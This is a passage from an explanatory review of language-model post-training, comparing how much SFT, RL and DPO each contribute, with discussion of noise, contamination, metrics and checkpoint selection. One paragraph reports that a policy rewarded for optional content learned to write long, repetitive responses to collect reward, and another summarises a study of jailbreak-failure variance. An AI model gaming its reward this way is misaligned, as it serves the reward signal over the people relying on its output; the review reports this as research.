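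Part of the overlap comes from measuring gains in percentage points, since a better model has fewer failures left to fix. On IFEval, online DPO removed 30% of the SFT checkpoint's failures and 27% of the RL checkpoint's, so it worked nearly as well after RL. On Multi-IF, it removed 28% of the SFT checkpoint's failures but only 9% of the RL checkpoint's, probably because online DPO and RL fix many of the same failures on that benchmark. A prompt-by-prompt comparison could confirm this.

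The experiment did not include RL after online DPO, so it does not show whether that order would also reach 89.6%. The run with DPO alone sampled 8 responses per prompt instead of 12. If more samples help, the full DPO recipe would have gained more, and the true overlap would be larger. The two treatments also used different amounts of data, since RL trained on about one million responses, while the DPO-only run would have generated about 1.9 million if it covered the same 243,000 prompts as the release version.

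IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The overlap combines four scores, so its standard error would be about 3 points if their errors were independent. It is probably smaller, because every model answered the same prompts, but an overlap of 2.1 points could still be chance. Multi-IF is a much larger test, so its overlap is harder to dismiss as chance, though each treatment had only one training run.

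### Running both orders

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each stage alone and with the two stages in both orders. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| SFT | 47.3 |
| RL | 49.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 52.5 |
| RL, then SFT | 37.4 |

RL raised the score by 15.4 points when applied to the base model and by 5.2 points when applied after SFT. SFT raised the base model's score by 13.3 points but lowered the RL model's score by 12.0. Fu and colleagues found that RL had left the policy with very low entropy, and that SFT then raised the entropy sharply as accuracy fell. Adding a KL penalty to the second SFT stage barely helped, and the final score was 38.3%.

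One way to share the credit is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It considers every order in which someone could add the stages to a recipe and averages what each stage contributes when it is added:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B)\big]$$

Here n is the number of stages, B is the set of stages added before stage i, and v is the score of the model trained with a given set. Each set has only one score, so the calculation needs a rule for which stage runs first when both are present. If SFT always runs first, adding it to a recipe that already has RL raises the score from 49.4% to 52.5%, or 3.1 points. SFT's credit is then the average of 13.3 and 3.1, and RL's is the average of 15.4 and 5.2.

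A stage's credit can also be its average gain over the two training orders as they actually ran. This includes the 12-point loss from running SFT last, and the credits add up to the average gain of the two pipelines.

| Method | SFT credit | RL credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between successive checkpoints | 13.3 | 5.2 | 18.5 |
| Shapley value, with SFT always run first | 8.2 | 10.3 | 18.5 |
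| Average over both training orders | 0.7 | 10.3 | 11.0 |

The same five scores can therefore make SFT look like the main contributor or almost irrelevant. The last row is the least useful for a developer, because half of it describes a pipeline nobody would choose. The 3.1-point difference is more relevant than any of these averages for deciding whether to keep SFT, because the finished model would lose that much without it.

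If online DPO followed by RL would also have reached Apertus's final scores, the Shapley method credits online DPO with 4.85 points on IFEval and 4.45 on Multi-IF, and RL with 4.55 on IFEval and 6.05 on Multi-IF. Successive differences credit online DPO with only 3.8 points on IFEval and 1.5 on Multi-IF.

These calculations also depend on how well the developers tuned each stage. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, reproduced Fu and colleagues' SFT recipe, and their model scored 48.3% on a slightly different set of tests. With a learning rate ten times higher, half the batch size and a different schedule, SFT scored 53.8%. When SFT is poorly tuned, RL can be credited with gains that better SFT would have produced. Software bugs similarly weakened other published SFT baselines. The order comparison probably gives SFT too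 little credit, although poor tuning alone is unlikely to explain a large loss from running SFT last.

The main obstacle to averaging over recipes is the amount of training required. With a fixed training order, three stages require 7 stage runs and four require 15, even when recipes share checkpoints. If every training order counts, four stages require 64. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by estimating the contributions of training data within a single run. Their method assigns credit to data and can't show what would have happened if a developer had skipped a stage. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) also assigns credit to data, in this case nine sources of preference data. It computes three values for each source, one per reward model, because a Shapley value depends on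 the score being divided.

### Matching the compute

Even when an RL model is compared with the SFT checkpoint it started from, its gain may have little to do with rewards. The RL model has had more training, usually on new prompts, and more SFT might have helped just as much. A matched-compute control therefore continues SFT with as much compute as the RL stage used.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets out the usual way to count training compute. For a model with N parameters, SFT takes about 6N operations per token. RL takes about 10N per token, with 2N for generating the responses, 2N for running them through the reference model and 6N for updating the policy. Without a reference model, RL takes about 8N.

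Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model trains for 500 RL steps, each with 128 prompts and eight 2,000-token responses per prompt. The run generates about a billion tokens and takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, enough for SFT on 1.7 billion tokens. Matching that with a set of 46,000 demonstrations averaging 4,000 tokens would take about nine more passes through the set. That much repetition would probably cause overfitting, so a fair control needs fresh demonstrations, ideally for the prompts that RL used. Matching GPU time instead of operations would allow even more SFT, because generating text one token at a time uses the hardware inefficiently.

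Whether SFT alone or RL alone works better can also depend on the compute budget. In the simplified setting of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), SFT alone does better at small budgets, because RL starts on a plateau where it earns little reward. RL alone does better at larger budgets, because it avoids the noise in the demonstrations. A control run at a single budget would not show this change. Using both stages is best wherever compute is the limiting factor.

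### Repeating the whole pipeline

Training runs with the same data and settings produce different models because random seeds affect the order of the examples and the responses the policy samples. Limozin and colleagues therefore ran their whole pipeline three times on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with new seeds for both SFT and RL. The average score on six mathematics tests was 52.2% after SFT (standard deviation 0.2 points) and 57.0% after RL (standard deviation 0.3 points). The 4.8-point gain from RL is far larger than the variation between runs. On AIME 2025 alone, the gain was only 1.6 points and the standard deviation was 0.7 points at both checkpoints, so that result is much less certain.

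Repeating only the last stage takes less compute than repeating the full pipeline, but it misses variation from the earlier stages. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three runs of a final stage from one shared checkpoint, with accuracies of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2%, and cautions that these don't measure variation across the full pipeline. If an earlier stage happened to go badly, all three runs would be affected.

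Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much each source of variation affects a safety outcome. They took 1-billion-parameter base models from 25 pretraining data recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe. Each base model then went through the same SFT and DPO twice, with only the order of the training examples changed. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse harmful requests.

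The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in that failure rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. About half of the variance therefore did not come from the choice of data or method. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 11% to 37% for the post-training order. Starting every branch from the same checkpoint removes differences between pretraining runs, but the result may then apply only to that run.

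The number of runs needed grows quickly as the expected gain shrinks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of δ at the usual 5% significance level, when scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, each version of the pipeline needs about

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that means about 16 runs per version for a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 98 for 2 points. Few developers could afford that, but many set-ups are less noisy. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models trained with RL on code. At 1.0, four runs per version would be enough for a 2-point gain, though the formula is somewhat optimistic for so few runs.

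Three runs also give only a rough idea of the variation. *PRIOR* (2026) ran RL three times from each of two SFT checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Final scores averaged 69.58% from one checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and 67.47% from the other, with a standard deviation of 1.08 points. The better checkpoint led in all three runs, but the other's standard deviation was more than five times as large, so a standard deviation measured on one pipeline may not apply to another.

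### Small tests and contaminated ones

The same checkpoint can also score differently each time it is tested. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models 20 times each and found that first-attempt accuracy on small tests could vary by 5 to 15 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten evaluations. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling answers, but the 30 questions may still happen to suit one model. Verma saw a ranking change when an evaluation grew from 36 examples to 500.

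Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated several 1.5-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained with RL from the same distilled DeepSeek model. The reported improvements on AIME 2024 all fell within the range of scores that the starting model got with different seeds. However, NVIDIA's much longer RL run, described in the previous section, did later improve the same model by about 15 points on mathematics.

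Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, can shift credit from one stage to another. If the SFT data contain test questions with their answers, memorised answers inflate the SFT gain and leave less for RL to improve. Xu and colleagues searched their SFT data for matches with 595 benchmarks and flagged 9,114 samples in one multilingual dataset. A manual check of 100 suggested that about 71% were translated benchmark questions, and the team removed the flagged samples. But some of their SFT and RL prompts used constraints from IFEval, so part of the gain on that test may reflect practice with the same kinds of constraint.

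Newer tests can help reveal overfitting. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that RL-trained models did much worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which is consistent with overfitting to the older exam. But the newer exam may just be harder, so the RL model's drop should be compared with that of the checkpoint it started from.

### Format and length

Format affects test scores just as it affects rewards. If an SFT checkpoint solves 60% of problems and formats 80% of its answers correctly, and the two are independent, it scores 48%. RL could raise that score to 60% just by fixing the format.

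Formatting failures can also look like seed noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of the same recipe for training a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Two runs scored 76.2% and 76.4%, and the third scored 68.7%. This gap was larger than any produced by changing the data or recipe. The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Reporting how often a program can read the answer, alongside accuracy, would help separate formatting failures from poor reasoning.

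Evaluation settings can turn a gain into a loss. On the HumanEval programming test, RL raised the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model's score from 85.3% to 86.0% when the model answered directly, but lowered it from 51.4% to 38.0% when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Xu and colleagues also give the released model two IFEval scores, 87.1% in the comparison with other models and 90.0% in the stage-by-stage evaluation. The 2.9-point difference is larger than the 2.1-point overlap between DPO and RL.

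Longer responses can be cut off at the token limit and marked wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, Limozin and colleagues' SFT model scored 24.6%, close to chance, and the RL model scored 40.6%. The SFT model could handle multiple-choice questions, since it scored 82.5% on the easier ARC-Challenge test. On the harder questions, it may have reached its 8,192-token limit before finishing. If so, part of RL's 16-point gain came from finishing more answers. Counting the unfinished responses would show whether this happened.

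When a judge model does the scoring, length can have the opposite effect, because judges often prefer longer answers. In the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, the average response grew from 253 tokens after RL to 495 after offline DPO. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a judged chat test, had risen from 25.9% to 59.4% by the end of the preference stage. Comparing answers of similar length would show how much of that gain reflects better content.

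### Choosing the metric

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a version that gives more credit to rare correct solutions, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and AIME problems. On pass@1, the new version led by 1.0 point in the main run but trailed in both repeat runs. On pass@256, it led in all three runs, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. The only consistent gain was in finding at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, but the main run's pass@1 score alone would have suggested a general improvement in accuracy.

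The choice of metric matters even more when one of the metrics resembles the reward. In *WaferSAGE*, Xu and Lian (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to describe defects on silicon wafers, first with SFT and then with RL. RL raised the average rating from a GPT-5-mini judge from 6.484 to 6.493 out of 10, and a rule-based score from 0.403 to 0.449. SFT therefore produced more than 99% of the total improvement over the original model as measured by the judge's ratings, but about 71% as measured by the rule-based score.

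The rule-based score rewards required keywords and penalises forbidden ones. The RL reward used the same keyword lists, so the score's rise mainly shows that RL raised its own reward. The two metrics had a correlation of only 0.29. The judge rated the RL model higher than the SFT model for its descriptions of defect shapes, but lower for defect locations and causes. With 54 wafers in the test set and no repeated training runs, the 0.009-point change in the overall rating is no evidence of improvement. Blind ratings from wafer engineers would better test whether RL made the descriptions more useful.

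## How much does each stage add in published models?

Lambert and colleagues set the precedent for stage-by-stage releases with Tülu 3 in 2024. The 8-billion-parameter model outperforms Meta's tuned version of the same base, but this comparison is between two complete training recipes and doesn't show how much SFT, DPO and RL each added. Scores measured after each stage do show this, within the limits described in the previous section, and several developers now publish them.

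Xu and colleagues evaluated Apertus 1.5 after SFT, after RL and after DPO. The 8-billion-parameter version then goes through a short extra stage, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). A judge model comments on a response using a published charter of values, and the policy learns to give each token the probability it would have given with those comments in its context. Karouzos and colleagues tested the released checkpoints of OLMo 3, and *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of six Arabic-centred models. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CALM Before the STORM*, trained a specialised model called STORM to turn planning problems described in words into code for an optimisation program. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to specialise in repairing machine-learning code with bugs inserted by another model.

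*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon. The model has 106 billion parameters, with 12 billion active for any one token, so it appears here only for comparison.

| Model | Size | Stages | Benchmarks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B | RL, DPO, SDPO | 37 development tests | +2.0, +5.5, +0.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B | RL, DPO, SDPO | 6 held-out tests | +2.0, +2.4, −0.9 |
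| Apertus 1.5 | 70B | RL, DPO | 37 development tests | +3.1, +5.9 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70B | RL, DPO | 6 held-out tests | +2.5, +0.7 |
| OLMo 3 Think | 7B | SFT, then DPO and RL together | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +36, +1 |
| STORM | 4B | SFT, RL | 5 optimisation tests | +1.6, +10.2 |
| Bug-repair Qwen3.5 | 9B | All training | Software repair (SWE-bench Lite) | +9 |
| Bug-repair Qwen3.5 | 9B | All training | Contest programming (LiveCodeBench) | +2 |
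| Jais 3 | 0.9B–375B | All stages | Arabic average | +9 to +35 |
| Rufus-Air | 106B | Reasoning RL | Science (GPQA) | +5.3 |
| Rufus-Air | 106B | Coding RL | Contest programming (LiveCodeBench) | +7.3 |
| Rufus-Air | 106B | Instruction RL | Checkable constraints (IFBench) | +14.0 |
| Rufus-Air | 106B | General agent RL | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | +7.8 |
| Rufus-Air | 106B | Coding agent RL | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | +2.2 |
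| Rufus-Air | 106B | Search agent RL | Web research (BrowseComp) | +3.0 |
| Rufus-Air | 106B | RL with a reward model | Judged chat (Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts) | +6.0 |

The gain from SFT alone is the hardest to find. Xu and colleagues prompted the base model differently from the later checkpoints. The 8B base model scored 66.2% on GSM8K with five worked examples, and the SFT checkpoint scored 77.0% with eight examples and a chat format, so part of the difference comes from the prompts. Chang and colleagues compared their SFT checkpoint with GLM-4.5-Air, a finished model that another developer trained from the same base, so that comparison doesn't measure the gain over the base model. The Jais 3 models started from finished models that had already been through SFT and RL, then went through more pretraining on Arabic and English text, SFT, a short preference stage and RL. Their gain therefore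 also includes the effects of the added pretraining and the preference stage.

OLMo 3 Think is the exception, gaining 36 points on GSM8K from the base model to the SFT checkpoint. Karouzos and colleagues found that at most 2% of the test overlapped with the post-training data, so copied questions can't explain much of the gain.

### Which abilities move at which stage

The Apertus scores cover enough tests to show where each ability improved. The next table gives the 8B model's average change in each group of development tests, excluding four tests on safety and values.

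| Group | Tests | RL | DPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions | 2 | +7.3 | +2.7 | +0.5 |
| Judged chat | 3 | +0.4 | +8.7 | +3.6 |
| Mathematics | 7 | +2.9 | +4.2 | −1.0 |
| Reasoning | 3 | +3.0 | +2.6 | −1.6 |
| Knowledge and reading, without CommonsenseQA | 5 | +1.7 | +6.1 | −0.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1 | −23.2 | +47.9 | −0.2 |
| Coding | 2 | +1.9 | −1.6 | +1.9 |
| Multilingual and cultural | 9 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
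| Tool use | 1 | +7.6 | +13.1 | −4.7 |

Scores on checkable instructions rose most during RL, and scores on judged chat rose almost entirely in the two later stages. The 70B model showed the same pattern, with RL raising its IFEval score by 7.3 points and the preference stage raising its AlpacaEval score by 33.5. Similarly, Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage added 24.7 points on Multi-Challenge, which tests instructions spread over several turns, and its final stage, RL against a reward model, added 14.4 points on judged creative writing. In all these cases the benchmark closely resembles the training signal, so the agreement between developers mostly shows that training improved what it targeted.

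Changes in abilities outside the training target are less predictable. Xu and colleagues left tool-use prompts out of RL because the servers hosting the tools were too slow, yet the 8B model's tool-use score rose by 7.6 points. This may be because the model submitted its answers through a special answer tool, which gave it some practice with the format. But the 70B model had the same practice and gained only 0.2 points.

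Gains in mathematics don't always come from the same stage. SFT produced nearly all of OLMo 3 Think's gain on GSM8K. Rufus-Air scored 90.8% on AIME 2025 after SFT and 88.3% after seven further RL stages, a difference within the noise of a 30-question exam. Both models had learned from millions of examples in SFT, including long reasoning written by stronger models, and there was little room for RL to improve their scores on those tests.

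STORM shows the opposite split, rising from 57.1% to 58.7% after SFT and to 68.9% after RL. It started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which already reasoned at length. For the SFT data, a stronger model read the 4B model's own attempts and inserted short hints, such as a reminder to let the optimisation program do a calculation instead of working it out by hand. The hints changed fewer than 2.6% of the tokens. Tang and colleagues intended this stage to correct habits and didn't expect it to raise the score. RL then rewarded correct final answers. The small SFT gain therefore reflects SFT's purpose here, and is little evidence of how much it could have added to a weaker model.

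The choice of metric also affects how much RL appears to improve coding, and a developer who reports only pass@10 could conclude that it did almost nothing. In the Apertus stage scores, RL added only 0.7 points on HumanEval, measured by pass@10, but 3.0 points on MBPP, another programming test, measured by pass@1. Rufus-Air's coding stage likewise added 7.3 points to pass@1 on LiveCodeBench but 2.3 to pass@8.

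### When a stage lowers a score

The strangest result in the Apertus table is on CommonsenseQA, a five-choice test of everyday knowledge. The 8B model scored 50.8% after SFT, 27.6% after RL and 75.5% after DPO. It is unlikely to have forgotten everyday facts during RL and relearned them from preference pairs. The test is scored from the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, not from a written answer, so RL may have disturbed those probabilities without removing the knowledge. The 70B model's score on CulturalBench, which uses similar scoring, fell from 75.6% to 55.3% after RL and recovered to 77.1% after DPO. However, the 8B model's score on TruthfulQA, which also uses option probabilities, rose in both stages, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation.

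CommonsenseQA's rebound accounts for 1.3 of the 5.5 points that DPO added to the 8B average. Without that test, RL would have added 2.7 points and DPO 4.4, so the two stages' gains would be much closer.

DPO lowered some scores at both sizes. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell by 4.5 points at 8B and 3.0 at 70B. HumanEval fell by about 3 points at each size. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, DPO raised the score by 2.0 points at 8B but lowered it by 8.5 at 70B.

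SDPO raised the 8B model's average score by only 0.2 points. Its scores on AlpacaEval and on a test of agreement with the charter each rose by about 10 points, while its scores on the other 35 tests fell by 0.4 points on average. Scores fell on five of the seven mathematics tests. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the model is for.

A stage can also help in one mode and hurt in another. Apertus users can switch on a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers. On ACPBench, a test of planning, RL raised the 8B score by 5.1 points with thinking off and lowered it by 6.3 with thinking on. The drop on HumanEval with thinking on, described in the previous section, continued after RL and left the released model at 26.2%, about half its score after SFT. The model's MBPP score rose slightly over the same stages, so overlong reasoning or answers that the scoring program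 couldn't read seem more likely causes than a comparable loss of programming ability.

Later stages can undo earlier gains unnoticed, because developers often test only the abilities that a stage targets. Rufus-Air's GPQA score rose from 68.2% to 73.5% in reasoning RL, then fell to 67.9% after coding RL. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint after instruction-following RL gave 71.1% and 73.4%, and the finished model scored 75.6%. Much of this movement could be noise, since GPQA's Diamond subset has only 198 questions, but then the 5.3-point gain credited to reasoning RL is uncertain too. The coding-agent stage raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 65.6% to 67.8%, but the finished model was back at 65.6%. Chang and colleagues didn't run that test after the search stage, so they can't tell which of the last two stages removed the gain.

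### Response length

RL doesn't consistently make responses longer in the published models, despite its reputation for doing so. The table gives the average length of Apertus responses on three chat tests.

| Model | SFT | RL | DPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 347 tokens | 359 | 338 | 347 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 367 tokens | 253 | 495 | – |

The 8B model gained 12.1 points on AlpacaEval during DPO while its responses became slightly shorter, so longer answers can't explain that gain. The 70B model gained more, and its responses became almost twice as long, although AlpacaEval's score includes a correction for length.

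Xu and colleagues tried several versions of DPO on the 70B model after RL, and whether responses got longer or shorter depended on the preference data. Responses averaged 501 tokens with offline DPO and 231 with online DPO, which uses the policy's own responses. They found the shorter responses brittle, so they trained the released model with offline DPO first and then online DPO.

In Rufus-Air, responses grew longer during coding RL until 11% to 28% of each batch hit the 64,000-token limit. After the team doubled the limit, both the reward and the test score started rising again. Instruction-following RL then cut the average response from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600. The reward was based only on required content, so padding didn't increase it and sometimes broke a constraint. When the team also rewarded optional content, the policy learned to write long, repetitive responses that covered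 as many of the options as possible. Both versions used the same algorithm, so the difference came from the reward.

### Development tests and held-out tests

Xu and colleagues used 37 development tests to guide their decisions and held six others out of checkpoint selection. From SFT to the released 8B model, the development average rose by 7.7 points, from 47.3% to 55.0%, and the held-out average by 3.5, from 48.2% to 51.7%. The held-out set has no tests of chat, instruction following, tool use or values, the areas with the largest development gains, so its smaller gain can't simply be attributed to overfitting.

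A fairer comparison uses only the development tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and multilingual ability. Leaving out CommonsenseQA, there are 24 of them.

| Stage, 8B model | All 37 development tests | 24 comparable tests | 6 held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | +2.0 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| DPO | +5.5 | +3.4 | +2.4 |
| SDPO | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Total | +7.7 | +4.7 | +3.5 |

On comparable tests, most of the apparent gap disappears. The gain from RL carried over in full to the held-out tests, and most of the gain from DPO did too. At 70 billion parameters, DPO's gain seems to have carried over less well, at 3.5 points on the comparable tests and only 0.7 on the held-out ones.

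Six tests are too few to be confident about either result. AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams, and ARC-Challenge account for about nine-tenths of the 8B model's held-out gain. GPQA fell by 2.7 points from a score already close to chance. GSM8K-Platinum is a corrected version of GSM8K, one of the development tests, so it is a less independent check for overfitting than the others. "Held out" means only that the team didn't consult a test when choosing checkpoints, so the training data could still contain very similar questions. Karouzos and colleagues found that OLMo 3's post-training data overlapped by 7% to 30% with six of their 15 evaluation tasks, including HumanEval, IFEval and two sets of competition mathematics.

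Testing a model on unfamiliar versions of a trained task helps show whether the skill generalizes. IFEval uses 25 common types of checkable instruction, and IFBench adds 58 new ones. Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage raised its IFEval score by 4.0 points and its IFBench score by 14.0. IFEval had less room to improve because it was already at 90.5%, and failures fell by similar proportions on both tests, 42% on IFEval and 39% on IFBench. The model seems to have become better at following constraints in general.

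Wu and colleagues tested transfer to tasks less like the training task. They trained their 9B model on 200 machine-learning projects containing inserted bugs, at three levels of difficulty. Its score rose from 24% to 33% on SWE-bench Lite, which uses real faults from general software projects, and from 69% to 71% on LiveCodeBench, where the model writes short programs for contest problems. SWE-bench Lite is much closer to the training task, since both involve finding a fault in a large collection of files. The gains show that the skill transferred, but they cover all of training, so they don't show whether SFT or RL was responsible.

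### Why a release is weak evidence about a method

Two stages with the same name can be very different. OLMo 3's Think and Instruct models both went through SFT, DPO and RL. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning after each stage, and they report each drop in diversity as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
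|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct 7B | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

DPO appears to reduce diversity in the Instruct model but not in the Think model, probably because their data and starting points differed. Think's SFT data came from two teacher models, and little diversity remained for DPO to remove. The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint and raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level.

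Tang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in accuracy. Before building STORM, they fine-tuned the same 4B model on existing problems with finished solutions but no reasoning. Its average accuracy fell from 57.1% to 51.2%. Its score on an easy test rose from 73.8% to 88.7%, but its score on the hardest test fell from 33.1% to 6.6%, probably because the model had stopped reasoning before it answered. SFT on the corrected attempts instead raised the average to 58.7%. The 7.5-point difference between the two versions of SFT is larger than most of the stage gains in the first table.

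Developers also choose which checkpoint to keep, often by its score on the same test they report. During coding RL, Chang and colleagues measured LiveCodeBench repeatedly and carried forward the checkpoint with the highest score, 75.9%. Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates the gain. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new questions would remove this bias.

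Releases usually omit the settings that didn't work, but the Apertus report includes some. In one search, the team ran a version of DPO on the older Apertus 1.0 8B model with 16 combinations of learning rate and β. The best raised the average by 5.5 points, and six failed to improve on the SFT checkpoint. A team with only enough compute for one or two runs could have concluded that DPO doesn't work. Chang and colleagues describe similar failures in their final stage. One set of prompts damaged coding and instruction following until the team filtered it, and another slowed the rise in reward while scientific reasoning got worse.

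A stage's gain also depends on how long it lasts. The Apertus 8B model's scores were still rising when RL stopped after 480 steps, and Rufus-Air's coding-agent stage ended when its computing budget ran out. Longer runs might have changed the ranking of the stages.

A published model may omit a stage for reasons unrelated to the stage's value. The 70B Apertus model skips SDPO because early trials made it worse at mathematics. After the release, Xu and colleagues traced the damage to mismatched tokenizer settings between the DPO and SDPO runs. With the settings corrected, training was stable and most abilities held steady. A reader who saw only the released training sequence might have concluded that SDPO doesn't suit larger models.

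## Does a better fine-tuned checkpoint make a better final model?

Developers usually test several SFT checkpoints and start RL from the one with the highest score. This makes sense only if RL preserves the ranking. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) put hundreds of models through both stages and found that RL often changes the ranking.

### SFT scores and final scores

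In a study that used more than a million GPU-hours, Kang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on worked mathematics solutions, then ran GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. They scored the models by average pass@1 over seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of Llama runs, a linear fit on the SFT score explained 43% of the variation in the final score, so a high SFT score only weakly predicted a high final score.

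Repeating the same examples was one way to get a misleading SFT score. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for up to four passes through the data, but its post-RL score stopped improving after two. Eight passes took four times as much compute as two and gave a better SFT score but a worse final model.

With the same SFT compute, two passes through half the examples usually beat one pass through all of them, both before and after RL. But heavy repetition of a small set could raise scores after SFT and lower them after RL. In one comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Llama models trained on repeated data scored about 5 points higher after SFT than models trained on more varied data, but about 6 points lower after RL.

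Training on the examples with the shortest solutions also raised SFT scores faster than training on random examples, but scores after reinforcement learning were clearly lower.

Qwen3-4B hardly fits the usual pattern. SFT substantially raised its score before RL, but most SFT datasets led to a lower final score than RL straight from the base model. Only the longest solutions and a mix of 10,000 of the longest with 10,000 of the shortest clearly improved the final score. Perhaps the other demonstrations added little to what the base model could already do, though the experiments don't test that.

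### Why the two scores come apart

Suppose a type of problem can be solved with algebra or with a diagram, and the demonstrations use algebra 70% of the time. A model that has learned this balance gives the two openings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and its average loss on this choice in new demonstrations is 0.61. After many more passes over the training data, the model might give them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Its average loss then rises to 1.39, because it gives very little probability to the diagram opening, which 30% of demonstrations use.

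Its test score may still go up. If the model is better at algebra than at diagrams, choosing algebra nearly every time gives more right answers. But some RL problems may need a diagram, and RL can reward that approach only if the policy tries it. A group of 16 samples from the first model almost always includes at least one diagram, while only 15% of groups from the second model do.

Loss on held-out demonstrations can therefore detect a narrowing that pass@1 misses, and so can pass@k at a large k. For example, a narrow checkpoint might always solve 40% of problems and never solve the rest, while a broad one solves 80% of problems, each 45% of the time. The narrow checkpoint has the higher pass@1, 40% against 36%, but at a large k the broad one's pass@k approaches 80% while the narrow one's stays at 40%.

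| | Narrow checkpoint | Broad checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 40% | 36% |
| Pass@64 | 40% | 80% |
| Groups of 16 with both right and wrong answers | 0% | 80% |

The narrow checkpoint has the better SFT score, but GRPO can't improve it because its sampled answers to each problem are either all right or all wrong. GRPO could raise the broad checkpoint's pass@1 towards 80% just by making the model more reliable on problems it already solves some of the time.

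Short examples mislead for a slightly different reason. The model learns them quickly because they resemble what it already writes, but they give it little practice at the long solutions that harder problems need. Kang and colleagues also capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, which may have exaggerated the effect, because the cap would penalise a model that had just learned to write long solutions until RL taught it to finish in time.

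### Better predictors

Kang and colleagues tested how well each measure predicted the ranking of SFT checkpoints by their score after RL. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted and actual rankings are identical.

| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT models | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition | Llama 8B | 16 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
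| Amount and repetition | Mistral 12B | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 8B | 17 | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral 12B | 12 | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

There is no entry for held-out loss where the choice of training examples varied, because each dataset had its own validation examples, so the losses aren't comparable. A model trained on short solutions will have a high loss on long ones even if it hasn't overfitted.

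Predicting the final score is harder than predicting the ranking. For the ten Mistral models in the second row, Kang and colleagues fitted a line to five and used it to predict the other five, repeating this over many random splits. On average, pass@1 explained 29% of the variation, pass@64 explained 57%, and held-out loss explained 79%. With so few models, the results varied a lot from split to split.

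The final scores are also somewhat inflated, because Kang and colleagues ran RL at least four times per recipe, tested at least four checkpoints in each run and reported the best result. This favours recipes whose results vary a lot.

These findings are compatible with the usual advice to select checkpoints by generated answers instead of held-out loss. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared selection rules across 60 mathematics runs and found that choosing by the accuracy of generated answers beat choosing by loss by 0.71 points. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) studied agents that answer questions in several steps. Held-out loss was lowest after the first pass in 10 of 11 runs, but the best task score always came from the third pass or later. Both studies measured accuracy straight after SFT, so loss can still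 be a good guide to the score after RL.
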